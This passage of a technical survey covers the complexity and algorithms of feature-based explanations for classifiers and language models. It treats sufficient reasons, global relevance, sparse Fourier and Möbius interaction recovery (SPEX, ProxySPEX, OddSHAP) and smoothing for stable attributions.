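The guarantee allows two kinds of error. The algorithm fails on some inputs, and the sets it returns may leave a small chance of a different output. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied the case where neither is allowed. They counted queries, meaning runs of the classifier, and assumed that every input has a sufficient reason of at most k bits. This k is a worst-case figure and can be much larger than C.

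The table gives the number of queries needed to find a sufficient reason of at most k bits for a function of n bits, leaving out constant factors:

| Function and access | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, each query one bit away from an earlier one | n | n |
| Monotonic, any queries | k⁸ log n | k log n |
| Arbitrary, any queries | 2ᵏ k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n |
| Monotonic, random examples only | 2ᵏ k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n |

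The factor 2ᵏ for arbitrary functions comes from functions that output 1 only when k unknown bits take k unknown values. If k is 20, a random query has about a one in a million chance of matching all of those values. Until a query matches them, nothing shows which bits keep the output at 0. If a small error is acceptable, such a function is trivial to explain. Its output is almost always 0, so even the empty set is relevant.

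A method that needs few queries can still take a long time to run. The method for arbitrary functions draws random examples and discards every set of k bits for which some example matches the input on those bits but has a different output. With 784 bits and k = 10, about 57,000 examples are enough for a 99% chance of success, but the method has to check about 2 × 10²² sets.

For monotonic functions, the older method of removing one bit at a time takes only about n queries. The k⁸ log n method adds influential bits to an empty set and trims the result at the end. With k = 10, it needs fewer queries than the older method only when n is in the billions. Both methods rely on the fact that no subset-minimal sufficient reason for a monotonic function has more than k bits. This fails for general functions, where such a reason can contain a fixed share of all n bits even when k is only about log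 n.

### Comparing with the function instead of the input

The 2021 algorithm both allows failures and measures size against an average. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) helps separate the effects of these two changes. It considers the problem of finding a sufficient reason for every input, where the size may grow with the worst-case k rather than with the size of the smallest sufficient reason for that input. Even then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size bounded by any function of k, however fast that function grows.

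The comparison with k does help if the algorithm can call an NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. The algorithm can then find a sufficient reason of size at most about k⁵ for every input. It repeatedly sets the most influential bit to a random value until the remaining bits no longer affect the output. It measures influence on a mixture of inputs, half with output 1 and half with output 0, because ordinary influence is tiny when one output is rare. This finds a sufficient reason for some input, and repeating the process up to 2k times finds one for the input in question.

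The oracle is not enough if the explanation's size must be close to the minimum for the particular input. Even approximating that minimum to within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above 0, is hard for NP^coNP. Satisfiability solvers can replace the oracle in practice, so the k⁵ result may be useful where they run fast. For the hard classifiers, that result does not limit the explanation's size, because some of their inputs have no sufficient reason smaller than the full set of padding inputs.

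### Inputs that are not coin flips

In the 2021 theorem, "most inputs" means most strings of fair coin flips. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like noise. Recognisable images are such a tiny share that the algorithm could fail on every one of them and still meet its guarantee.

Blanc and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it assumes uniform, binary inputs, though they don't believe this assumption is necessary. Smyth's theorem holds whenever the inputs are independent, and the link between implicit trees and explanations holds for any distribution. The obstacle to dropping the assumption is the analysis of the tree-learning algorithm.

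*Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (2023) extends learning algorithms from uniform inputs to distributions that a shallow decision tree can divide into uniform pieces. Its algorithm first learns the tree, then runs a uniform-input learner in each leaf. For general distributions of this kind, the algorithm must request samples with chosen bits fixed. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) removes that requirement and uses only random examples.

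Both papers are about predicting a function's outputs, but the same decomposition should also work for explaining them. Within a leaf, the remaining bits are fair coin flips, so the 2021 algorithm could run there, provided the classifier has a low C on that leaf. The explanation would then include the bits tested on the way to the leaf. This could suit a table in which a few columns determine how the others are distributed. Photographs fit poorly, because a tree of depth 20 tests at most 20 pixels of each image and treats the rest as independent noise.

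### Averaging relevance

Bassan and colleagues measure how well a set S explains the network as a whole. Draw a random input x, keep its values on S, and draw a second input z that agrees with x on S. The global relevance of S is the probability that both have the same output:

V(S) = average over x of P( Φ(z) = Φ(x) | zₛ = xₛ )

Local relevance can fall when we fix another bit, but global relevance cannot. To see why, suppose the output is 1 with probability g once the bits in S have certain values. Both draws then give 1 with probability g² and both give 0 with probability (1 − g)². The sum is lowest at g = 1/2 and rises as the output becomes more certain. Now suppose a further bit is 1 with probability P₁ and 0 with probability P₀, and that g becomes g₁ or g₀ accordingly. Fixing this bit raises the probability of agreement by

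2 P₁ P₀ (g₁ − g₀)²

which is never negative. Bassan and colleagues prove this for any distribution, and extend it to several classes and to continuous inputs.

For the function x₁ OR x₂ with fair coin flips as inputs, fixing x₂ raises the global relevance from 0.625 to 0.75. The local relevance still falls at the input (1, 0), but the gains at inputs where x₂ = 1 outweigh that drop, because x₂ = 1 guarantees the output.

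### Growing and shrinking gains

If the inputs are also independent, global relevance is supermodular, meaning that the gain from adding a bit grows, or at least never shrinks, as the set gets larger. For x₁ OR x₂, the first bit adds 0.125 and the second adds 0.25. Bassan and colleagues show that fixing one bit raises the later gain from another by

2 P₁ P₀ Q₁ Q₀ (g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀)²

averaged over the values of the bits already fixed. Here Q₁ and Q₀ are the probabilities of the first bit's two values, and the four g terms are the probabilities of output 1 for each combination of the two bits. The expression in brackets is zero when their effects simply add up, so the extra gain comes entirely from their interaction.

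Independence is necessary. In the earlier table of photographs with boats and water, a classifier that responds only to water has a global relevance of 0.5 when nothing is fixed. Fixing the boat raises it to 0.82, because photographs with boats usually also show water. If the water is already fixed, the gain from fixing the boat shrinks from 0.32 to zero.

A contrastive reason is a set S of inputs whose change alters the output. The global version uses the probability that the output changes when we redraw the inputs in S and keep the others fixed. This probability is 1 minus the global relevance of the inputs outside S, so adding an input raises it by less as S grows. Functions with this property are called submodular, and greedy methods are known to work well on them. With two classes, the probability of a change never exceeds one half, even when we redraw every input, so the threshold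 has to be lower than for sufficient reasons.

### Two greedy searches

The first greedy search starts with all inputs. At each step it removes the one whose loss lowers V least, and it stops when any further removal would take V below δ. Because V is monotone, the result is subset-minimal. (The loop printed in the paper stops as soon as some removal would break the threshold, which can be too early. The proof uses the rule given here.)

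The search takes polynomial time whenever V is easy to compute. For a decision tree with independent inputs, we can compute V by comparing all pairs of leaves. For any network and any finite dataset, we can compute it by comparing all pairs of examples. But with a dataset, a set can again look relevant only because no two examples have the same values on it.

The result need not be unique. For the majority vote of 21 random bits and a suitable δ, every set of 11 bits is subset-minimal, so there are 352,716 equally good explanations.

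The second search looks for a set of nearly minimum size. It starts with no inputs and keeps adding the one that raises the value most until it reaches δ. For contrastive reasons, a classic theorem on submodular functions limits the result to a factor of about

ln( V′(all inputs) / smallest V′(single input) )

times the minimum size, up to a constant, where V′ is the probability that the output changes. If redrawing everything changes the output half the time and redrawing any single input changes it at least 1% of the time, the logarithm is about 3.9.

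For sufficient reasons, Bassan and colleagues also state a bound, with an extra term that compares the gain from adding an input last with the gain from adding it first. Their proof discards inputs that bring no gain on their own, on the grounds that they are redundant. This is a mistake when two inputs matter only together. Consider

(exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1) OR (y₁ AND y₂ AND … AND y₈)

with fair coin flips and δ = 0.99. Fixing x₁ and x₂ gives a global relevance of 0.996. But neither has any effect alone, while each y brings a tiny gain, so the search adds all eight y's first and returns all ten inputs. With more y's, the result can be any number of times too large, while the stated bound stays below a constant. The search fails here for the same reason that Anchors does, and choosing by noise sensitivity would avoid the problem.

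### A dataset with independent inputs

Bassan and colleagues state both size bounds for an empirical distribution with independent features, and describe them as constant for a fixed dataset D. For contrastive reasons, the factor is on the order of ln |D|. But the two assumptions together are very demanding, because if m inputs vary independently, every combination of their values must occur in the data. The dataset must therefore contain at least 2^m examples, so with 10,000 examples, at most 13 inputs can vary.

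With 10,000 examples and 13 inputs, the bound is no better than returning every input. The proof limits the logarithm to 2 ln 10,000, or about 18, while returning all 13 inputs gives an explanation at most 13 times the minimum size. The finer bound, based on the effect of each input, can still be informative.

We can also keep the independence assumption without using a dataset. Submodularity holds for any distribution with independent features, and we can estimate how often the output changes by sampling. Bassan and colleagues leave open how much estimation error the guarantees can tolerate.

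### Hardness with one data point

Bassan and colleagues define relevance by conditioning, but their proof that local explanations are hard to compute with a one-example dataset uses replacement. This hardness may therefore contrast less sharply with these results than it seems to. In the proof, the dataset's one example is all zeros and the input being explained is all ones. The classifier outputs 1 if a given formula is true or if every feature is 1. If a separate check shows that all ones does not satisfy the formula, the full set of features is subset-minimal exactly when the formula has no solution.

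The argument does not work under conditioning, because no example agrees with the explained input on even one bit, which leaves the relevance of every nonempty set undefined. The proof also sets δ = 1. Under conditioning, this case is easy when the dataset contains the explained input, because removing inputs one at a time then finds a subset-minimal set for any network.

Replacement can also make global relevance non-monotonic. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when two bits differ, and the data consist of 00 and 11, which occur equally often. With nothing fixed, the output is always 0 and the global relevance is 1. If we fix the first bit and take the second from another example, the bits differ half the time, so the relevance drops to 0.5.

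The one-point proof therefore doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because it also changes how the free inputs get their values. A fairer comparison uses independent inputs, for which conditioning and replacement give the same result. For decision trees whose inputs are independent fair coin flips, finding a subset-minimal relevant set is NP-hard for a single output but takes polynomial time for global relevance.

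### Rare outputs

People often want an explanation because an output is unusual, but averages give unusual outputs little weight. Suppose a fraud detector flags 1% of payments. The global relevance of the empty set of inputs is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98, so at δ = 0.98 the global explanation is that no inputs matter. For a customer whose payment was flagged, the local relevance of that explanation is 0.01.

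The 2021 algorithm would have a similar weakness even if it were extended to work for realistic payments. With β = 0.01, it could fail on every flagged payment. Guaranteeing an explanation for at least 90% of them would require β = 0.001, and the size bound grows as β falls.

Even when outputs are not rare, a set with a high average relevance can fail on many inputs. If its global relevance is 0.95, its local relevance is at least 0.9 for at least half of all inputs, but may be lower for the rest. Sampling completions can show whether the set works for a particular input. If it does not, finding a small set that does is the original local problem, and the high average does not guarantee a solution.

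## Functions with few interactions between inputs

An additive model is easy to explain because its inputs never interact, but this also means it can't handle a double negative. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes only from the two words together. A milder restriction allows such interactions but requires that they be few, or that each involve few inputs.

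### Splitting a function into terms

The three-input circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 0). Let aᵢ be 1 if bit i has the same value as in that input, and −1 if it has the opposite value. The circuit then computes

Φ = (5 + a₁ + a₂ + 3a₃ + a₁a₂ − a₁a₃ − a₂a₃ − a₁a₂a₃) / 8

Every function of n bits has exactly one Fourier expansion, which is a sum of up to 2ⁿ terms. Each term is a coefficient times the product of the aᵢ for some set of inputs. The order of a term is the size of that set.

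The expansion makes a relevant set easy to check. A free input is equally likely to take either value, so its aᵢ averages zero, and so does every term that contains it. The chance that the output stays 1 is the sum of the terms whose inputs are all fixed. Fixing x₁ gives (5 + 1)/8, or 3/4. Fixing x₁ and x₂ gives (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8 = 1, and fixing x₃ gives (5 + 3)/8 = 1.

To compute SHAP values, we divide each term equally among its inputs. The share of x₃ is 3/8 − 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/24 = 5/24, which is the value we found earlier from the SHAP formula. If a classifier has a thousand known terms, either calculation takes at most a thousand additions, however many inputs there are.

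Methods for language models usually mask words instead of flipping bits. They replace some words with a placeholder and record the model's output, such as the score for "positive review". For a given text, this output is a function of n binary variables, each set to "kept" or "masked", and this function has its own Fourier expansion.

The Möbius expansion is an alternative that uses switches kᵢ equal to 1 for a kept input and 0 for a masked one. A Möbius term contributes only when all its inputs are kept, so it acts like an AND. If masking flips a bit of the circuit, the expansion is

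f = k₁k₂ + k₃ − k₁k₂k₃

This has three terms, while the Fourier expansion of the same function has eight. The gap is much wider for an AND of ten inputs, which has one Möbius term but 1,024 Fourier terms. The function that is 1 when an odd number of the ten inputs are kept, and 0 otherwise, has only two Fourier terms, including the constant, but 1,023 Möbius terms. Whether a network has few interactions therefore depends on the expansion, though the difference is modest if all terms have low order. For example, a term of order five in one expansion becomes at most 32 terms in the other.

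### How much the restriction saves

A function of 100 inputs can have 2^100 terms, or about 10^30. If no term involves more than two inputs, there are only 5,051: a constant, 100 single inputs and 4,950 pairs. We could then find all the coefficients by running the network on 5,051 suitable masks and solving linear equations.

This soon becomes impractical at higher orders, because 100 inputs have about 79 million possible terms of order five or less. If the function is sparse, meaning that only a few terms are large, an algorithm can find those terms without listing all of them. Kushilevitz and Mansour gave such an algorithm, with a guarantee, in 1991. It divides the terms into those that contain the first input and those that don't, and uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each group. It discards groups with a small sum, divides the rest by the second input, and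 continues. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the squares of all coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 100 groups at each step can have a sum of 0.01 or more. The work therefore grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. But each estimate takes many queries, which requires a lot of compute when every query means running a language model.

### Recovering terms from a language model

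SPEX needs fewer queries because it chooses masks that let it identify many terms at once. In its standard setting, it works as follows:

1. Form eight random groups of inputs and switch them between kept and masked in every combination. This gives a family of 256 masks.
2. Run the model on each mask and convert the outputs into 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients in a different batch of terms. If few terms are large, many batches contain only one large term.
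3. Repeat the family with certain inputs flipped between kept and masked. A term changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its inputs, so the pattern of signs identifies the term.
4. Subtract each identified term from the totals of two other families, which may leave another large term alone in its batch. Continue until no more terms appear.

Flipping one input at a time in step 3 would take one repetition per input. SPEX instead chooses which inputs to flip using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. For 93 to 215 inputs, 40 repetitions are enough, and the total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. For 974 to 1,992 inputs, the total is 43,008.

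Kang and colleagues tested the recovered terms on 10,000 new random masks per text. They report R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the terms predict. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. LIME, one of the baselines, fits a linear model without interactions.

| Model and task | Inputs | Average number of terms | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
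|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, questions about a paragraph | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The SHAP figures are a weak comparison, since SHAP values must add up to the output on the full text and are not meant to predict outputs under random masks. LIME is a fairer baseline. On short texts, methods that fit every interaction up to a given order match SPEX, but they become too slow as the text grows. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, one that fits interactions up to order three reaches 0.98, against 0.97 for SPEX.

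The evidence for sparsity is strongest for the small sentiment classifier. About 80 of the many possible terms predict 71% of the variation for reviews of more than a thousand words. For the Llama model, 37% to 45% of the variation remains unexplained on the two long-input tasks in the table. This unexplained variation could come from many small interactions or from large ones that SPEX missed.

Individual terms can still be informative. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the underlying function is not sparse, and they left a theoretical analysis of the method to future work.

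### Using trees to find interactions

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by assuming that interactions form a hierarchy. For example, if three words interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. They checked this on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, using terms recovered by SPEX. When they removed one input from a strong term, the remaining set was also a strong term more than 80% of the time.

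Decision trees suit this structure because they add one input at a time. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier terms exactly. Where a tree tests input i, the average of the two branches gives the terms without i, and half their difference gives the terms with i. About 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full set did.

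The number of queries is between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 inputs. The tests covered DistilBERT and Llama models on texts of 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences. They also covered the image-text model CLIP, with 60 to 85 image patches and words. On average, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear fit that sets most coefficients to zero.

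The hierarchy is an additional restriction, and ProxySPEX does worse without it. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random interactions of five inputs each, without any smaller interactions among those inputs, and ProxySPEX's trees performed poorly on it. The greedy search in Anchors fails for the same reason when an output depends on whether exactly one of two bits is 1.

Modeling interactions is also not always worth the extra queries. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. A method that ignored interactions did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. However, the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations, ten times as many as in this comparison.

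### From terms to SHAP values

A short list of Fourier terms can approximate SHAP values if the omitted terms are small. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a bound on the error in terms of the sum of the squares of the omitted terms. This guarantee applies to any model for which we can bound that sum.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) shows that if masking always uses the same placeholder, SHAP values depend only on Fourier terms of odd order, which are half of the possible terms. A term of even order has the same value when we swap the kept and masked inputs, so its effects cancel in the SHAP formula. For the circuit with masking that flips each bit, the SHAP value of x₃ is twice the sum of its odd terms' shares, 2 × (3/8 − 1/24) = 2/3. The cancellation also explains why estimates improve when each mask is paired with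 its opposite.

Their method, OddSHAP, uses trees to choose promising terms of odd order and fits their coefficients to the outputs by regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) also adds interaction terms to the regression but doesn't drop the even ones, and its running time grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 inputs, using roughly 100 queries per input. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5. FourierSHAP, an earlier method that fits a sparse Fourier expansion and computes the SHAP values from it, came last with 9.1. On the two tasks with a language model and a vision transformer, an estimator that corrects the errors of a tree model was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP.

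FourierSHAP relies on sparsity, so its estimates can stay wrong however many queries it makes if the function isn't exactly sparse. OddSHAP's estimates are certain to reach the true values, but only as the number of queries approaches 2ⁿ.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address the same bias for interactions. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes each interaction of the fitted trees in time proportional to the number of tree nodes, while the method used in ProxySPEX can take time exponential in tree depth. ProxySHAP can also estimate and correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the previous best methods for small and large numbers of queries, and it ran on models with more than 1,000 inputs. For larger numbers of inputs, Thies and colleagues could compute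 exact values for comparison only for models with a special structure, such as trees.

The correction becomes unreliable for interactions among more inputs. With n inputs and m queries, the bound on its variance grows like n^(k−1)/m for interactions of order k. For 100 inputs, that is 100/m for pairs but 1,000,000/m for groups of four. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 inputs, it took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

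### Why trained networks might have few interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that sparse interactions come from the tasks that networks learn, whatever their architecture. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved a bound on the number of strong Möbius terms. It concerns u(m), the average score when m of the n inputs are kept, minus the score when all of them are masked. They assume three conditions:

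- No interaction involves more than M inputs.
- Keeping more inputs never lowers the average score u(m).
- The score does not collapse under masking: for any m′ below m, u(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p × u(m), for some constant p.

The averages are informative because an interaction of order k survives masking only if all k inputs are among those kept. Each u(m) is therefore a weighted sum of the total effects of the interactions of each order. The third condition prevents u(m) from growing faster than m^p, and this limits the totals. Ren and colleagues conclude that the number of interactions of order k with an effect of at least τ is at most about

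u(1) × n^(p+δ) / (τ |η|)

Here δ is a correction to the exponent (not the relevance threshold), and η is the share of order-k effects that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. With 100 inputs, p = 1.5 and no correction, n^p is 1,000, compared with 75 million possible interactions of order five.

They tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences. They picked ten words from each sentence so they could compute all 1,024 interactions. The average score rose steadily with the number of kept words in 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The models had about 29 to 51 strong interactions per sentence, counting those with at least 5% of the effect of the strongest one. The bound was 184 to 293. Even sentences that didn't meet the second condition had only about 43 to 80 strong interactions, so that condition isn't necessary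 for sparsity.

The experiments provide less evidence about the first condition, because Ren and colleagues set M to 9. With ten words, this excludes only one of the 1,024 interactions. But the proof needs the condition. For example, a network that outputs 1 when it sees at least one blue patch of sky satisfies the other two conditions, but its Möbius expansion has a term of the same size for every nonempty set of patches. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest treating the whole group of patches as one concept. Their other exceptions are periodic functions, random noise and tasks such as deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s.

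The bound is also hard to apply to long inputs. The correction δ depends on the interactions and has no fixed upper limit. Computing η exactly requires the effect of every interaction of that order, and the theorem does not provide a fast way to find the strong ones.

Noise makes Möbius terms difficult to find in practice, because a term of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs and small random errors accumulate. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for recovering sparse Möbius terms failed for this reason, which is why SPEX uses the Fourier expansion. Li and Zhang, from the Shanghai group, had already proposed a way to estimate and remove the noise. The three conditions are still used, for example in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies the fine-tuning of language models.

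### Smoothing away interactions

Smoothing changes a classifier so that large interactions have less effect. One reason to smooth a classifier is that explanations can be fragile. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vision transformer recognises a sea turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selected. When three more patches are visible, the transformer's answer changes to "coral reef".

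An explanation, here a set of inputs, is hard-stable with radius r if adding up to r more inputs never changes the prediction. Its soft stability rate is how often the prediction stays the same when a random choice of up to r inputs is added. If r equals the number of remaining inputs, each of them is kept or masked with equal probability. The soft stability rate is then the set's relevance under random masking, as long as the set alone gives the same prediction as the full input.

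Jin and colleagues estimate this rate by sampling, which works for any classifier. About 18,400 runs estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the prediction doesn't change in 299 runs, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions change it. They describe this 299-run test as certifying hard stability, but it can miss rare exceptions. With 180 remaining patches, there are 972,151 ways to add up to three, and if only one of them changed the prediction, 299 runs would almost certainly miss it.

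*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) obtains hard stability without exceptions by replacing the classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the original's scores over random masks that keep each input with probability λ. A Möbius term of order k contributes only when the mask keeps all k of its inputs, so smoothing multiplies the term by λ^k. At λ = 0.8, this leaves 64% of the effect of a pair and about 1% of the effect of a group of 20.

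The guarantee holds because adding an input affects a class score only when the random mask keeps that input. Each addition therefore changes a score between 0 and 1 by at most λ, and shrinks the top class's lead over any other class by at most 2λ. Since the lead is at most 1, a guarantee for three additions requires λ to be below 1/6, which means the classifier receives less than a sixth of the image at a time.

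This costs accuracy because smoothing also removes interactions that the task needs. With λ = 1/2, the circuit f = k₁k₂ + k₃ − k₁k₂k₃ becomes

k₁k₂/4 + k₃/2 − k₁k₂k₃/8

If x₁ and x₂ are kept and x₃ is masked, the original output is 1, but the smoothed score is only 1/4, so a threshold of 1/2 would give the wrong answer. The stability guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

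Jin and colleagues recommend combining milder smoothing with their sampling test. They prove that smoothing raises a lower bound on the soft stability rate by multiplying the gap between the bound and 1 by λ. For example, smoothing with λ = 0.8 raises a bound of 0.6 to 0.68. They report that mild smoothing made classifiers more stable and reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Finding the smallest set

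If the class itself had only low-order terms, even minimum-size relevant sets would be easy to find. Nisan and Szegedy proved in the 1990s that a function with outputs 0 and 1 and no term above order d depends on at most d × 2^(d−1) inputs. For order two, the limit is four inputs, so we could try every subset of them. Few useful classifiers are this simple. For example, the majority vote of 101 bits has terms of every odd order up to 101.

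The experiments on language models concern scores, not classes. The final threshold matters here, as it does for additive models, because it can turn a score with few terms into a class with many. For example, the majority vote has many terms, although the score it compares with the threshold is a sum of single bits. The terms of a score give its average when some inputs are fixed, but they don't directly give the probability that the class stays the same.

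Even if we settle for the average score, pairwise interactions are enough to make the best set of inputs to fix hard to find. Suppose each input is a point in a graph where every point has the same number of lines, and a network outputs the share of lines whose two ends are both 1. We want to explain its output when all inputs are 1. If each free input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a line counts 1 on average when both ends are fixed, 1/2 when one end is fixed and 1/4 when neither is. For k fixed inputs, the average depends only on how many lines connect the fixed points, and it is highest when every pair is connected. Finding such a set is the clique problem, which is NP-complete even for these graphs. With 100 inputs, the score has at most 5,051 terms and we can compute the average for any set immediately, but no fast method is known for choosing the best set.

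In practice, this search can be manageable. Butler and colleagues used the terms from ProxySPEX to find the inputs whose removal would change the output most. They wrote the problem as an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that is NP-hard in general, but with a sparse list of terms, solving it took negligible time compared with running the language model. A similar search could propose small relevant sets. Running the network a few hundred times would then be enough to check whether a proposed set is relevant, but not whether it is the smallest.

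An expansion with an R² of 0.9 may still be badly wrong about the set of inputs we want to use as an explanation, because R² reflects the average error over all masks. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps ten particular inputs, so the mean squared error on those masks can be up to 1,024 times the overall mean.

### What it means to mask an input

The number of interactions also depends on the placeholder. The circuit has three Möbius terms at (1, 1, 0) if masking flips each bit. If masking sets each bit to 0 instead, x₃ doesn't change when masked, and the output is 1 whatever we mask. The expansion is then the constant 1, even though the circuit uses all three inputs.

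Swapping the roles of "kept" and "masked" can have an equally large effect. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) notes that this swap turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction. For the network that detects blue patches, the exponentially many terms reduce to a constant and one term that is active when no patch is blue.

To mask parts of inputs, Kang and colleagues replaced words with a marker for unknown words and blurred regions of images. In their fidelity tests, they masked about half of each text at a time, which rarely happens in ordinary use. Their results show that the models respond fairly simply to such damaged inputs. Replacing the masked words with other plausible words could produce more interactions or fewer.

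## What search methods achieve on trained networks

The hardness proofs concern worst-case networks, while practitioners search for relevant inputs in trained ones. If their searches worked well, that would be some evidence that training avoids the hard cases. Heuristic searches find small sets of inputs quickly but without a guarantee, and the proof-based searches that provide one slow down sharply as networks grow.

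### The rate-distortion heuristic

Macdonald and colleagues proposed a heuristic called rate-distortion explanation alongside their hardness results. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the length of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after decompression. Here the rate is the number of fixed inputs, and the distortion is half the squared change in the network's score, averaged over random values for the other inputs. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, a set of fixed inputs is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2.

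To avoid choosing among 2^d sets, the heuristic lets each input be partly fixed:

1. Give every input i a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.2.
2. Replace the input's value xᵢ with sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ, where nᵢ is random noise whose mean and variance match the training data.
3. Estimate the resulting distortion D(s).
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower D(s) + λ(s₁ + … + s_d), and repeat from step 2.

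The constant λ is the penalty for including an input. At λ = 0.5, raising an input's weight from 0 to 1 improves the objective only if it lowers the distortion by more than 0.5.

Estimating the distortion by sampling would take many runs of the network at every step. The heuristic instead pushes means and variances through the layers. If a neuron's total is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output after the ReLU is

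σ f(μ/σ) + μ F(μ/σ)

where f is the standard bell curve and F is the area under it to the left of a point. For μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives 0.40. A similar formula gives the variance. The method then treats the outputs as normally distributed again and moves on to the next layer, so a single pass yields an estimate for the whole network.

The estimate can be wrong because a ReLU's output is not normally distributed and because the simpler version ignores correlations between neurons. If two neurons always have the same value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but this version adds their variances. A second version tracks the 30 strongest patterns of correlation in the inputs.

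### Tests on digits and photographs

Macdonald and colleagues tested the heuristic on two image classifiers. One was a small convolutional network with 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The other was VGG-16, a much larger network with 93.5% accuracy on photographs from the STL-10 dataset. They compared the heuristic with seven established methods, including SHAP and LIME.

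The comparison starts from a random image and restores the original pixels in the order each method ranks them. With a good ranking, the network's score soon returns to its original value. On 50 digits, the heuristic lowered the distortion fastest. For a 6, it highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes the digit from a 0 or an 8. On 50 photographs, it was best when few pixels were fixed, but other methods did better for some larger sets. The test favours the heuristic somewhat because it measures the quantity the heuristic minimises.

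Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, replaced the penalty λ with a fixed budget of k inputs. The Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm suits such a limit because it does not need a separate step to bring the weights back within the budget. At each step, it finds the k inputs whose weights, if increased, would reduce the distortion most, then moves all the weights part of the way towards fixing only those inputs.

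A set of inputs that is good for one budget can be poor for another, so they also looked for rankings that work well at every set size. For photographs, they averaged the solutions for 15 budgets between 2,000 and 50,000 of the 150,528 inputs, and the average beat the original heuristic at every set size. For digits, optimising the whole ranking at once worked best. This method requires a table with an entry for each pairing of an input with a rank. A digit needs 614,656 entries, but a photograph would need about 23 billion, so they did not try the method on photographs.

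Larger budgets mostly added inputs to the sets found for smaller ones. In the hand-wired classifiers, the sets for small and large budgets can be very different, because the small relevant sets consist of copies of variables and the large fallback set consists of padding. The overlap therefore suggests that these trained networks are less prone to this. But a local search may also return overlapping sets because it follows a similar path each time.

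On the photographs, however, when the test had restored between 30% and 70% of the inputs, restoring more did not always bring the score closer to its original value. The researchers attribute this to the rankings, which they had optimised only for sets of up to about a third of the inputs. Even so, the result shows that fixing more of a real photograph can make a trained network's score less stable, so the non-monotonicity that the hardness proof relies on occurs in practice.

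### Artefacts and missing lower bounds

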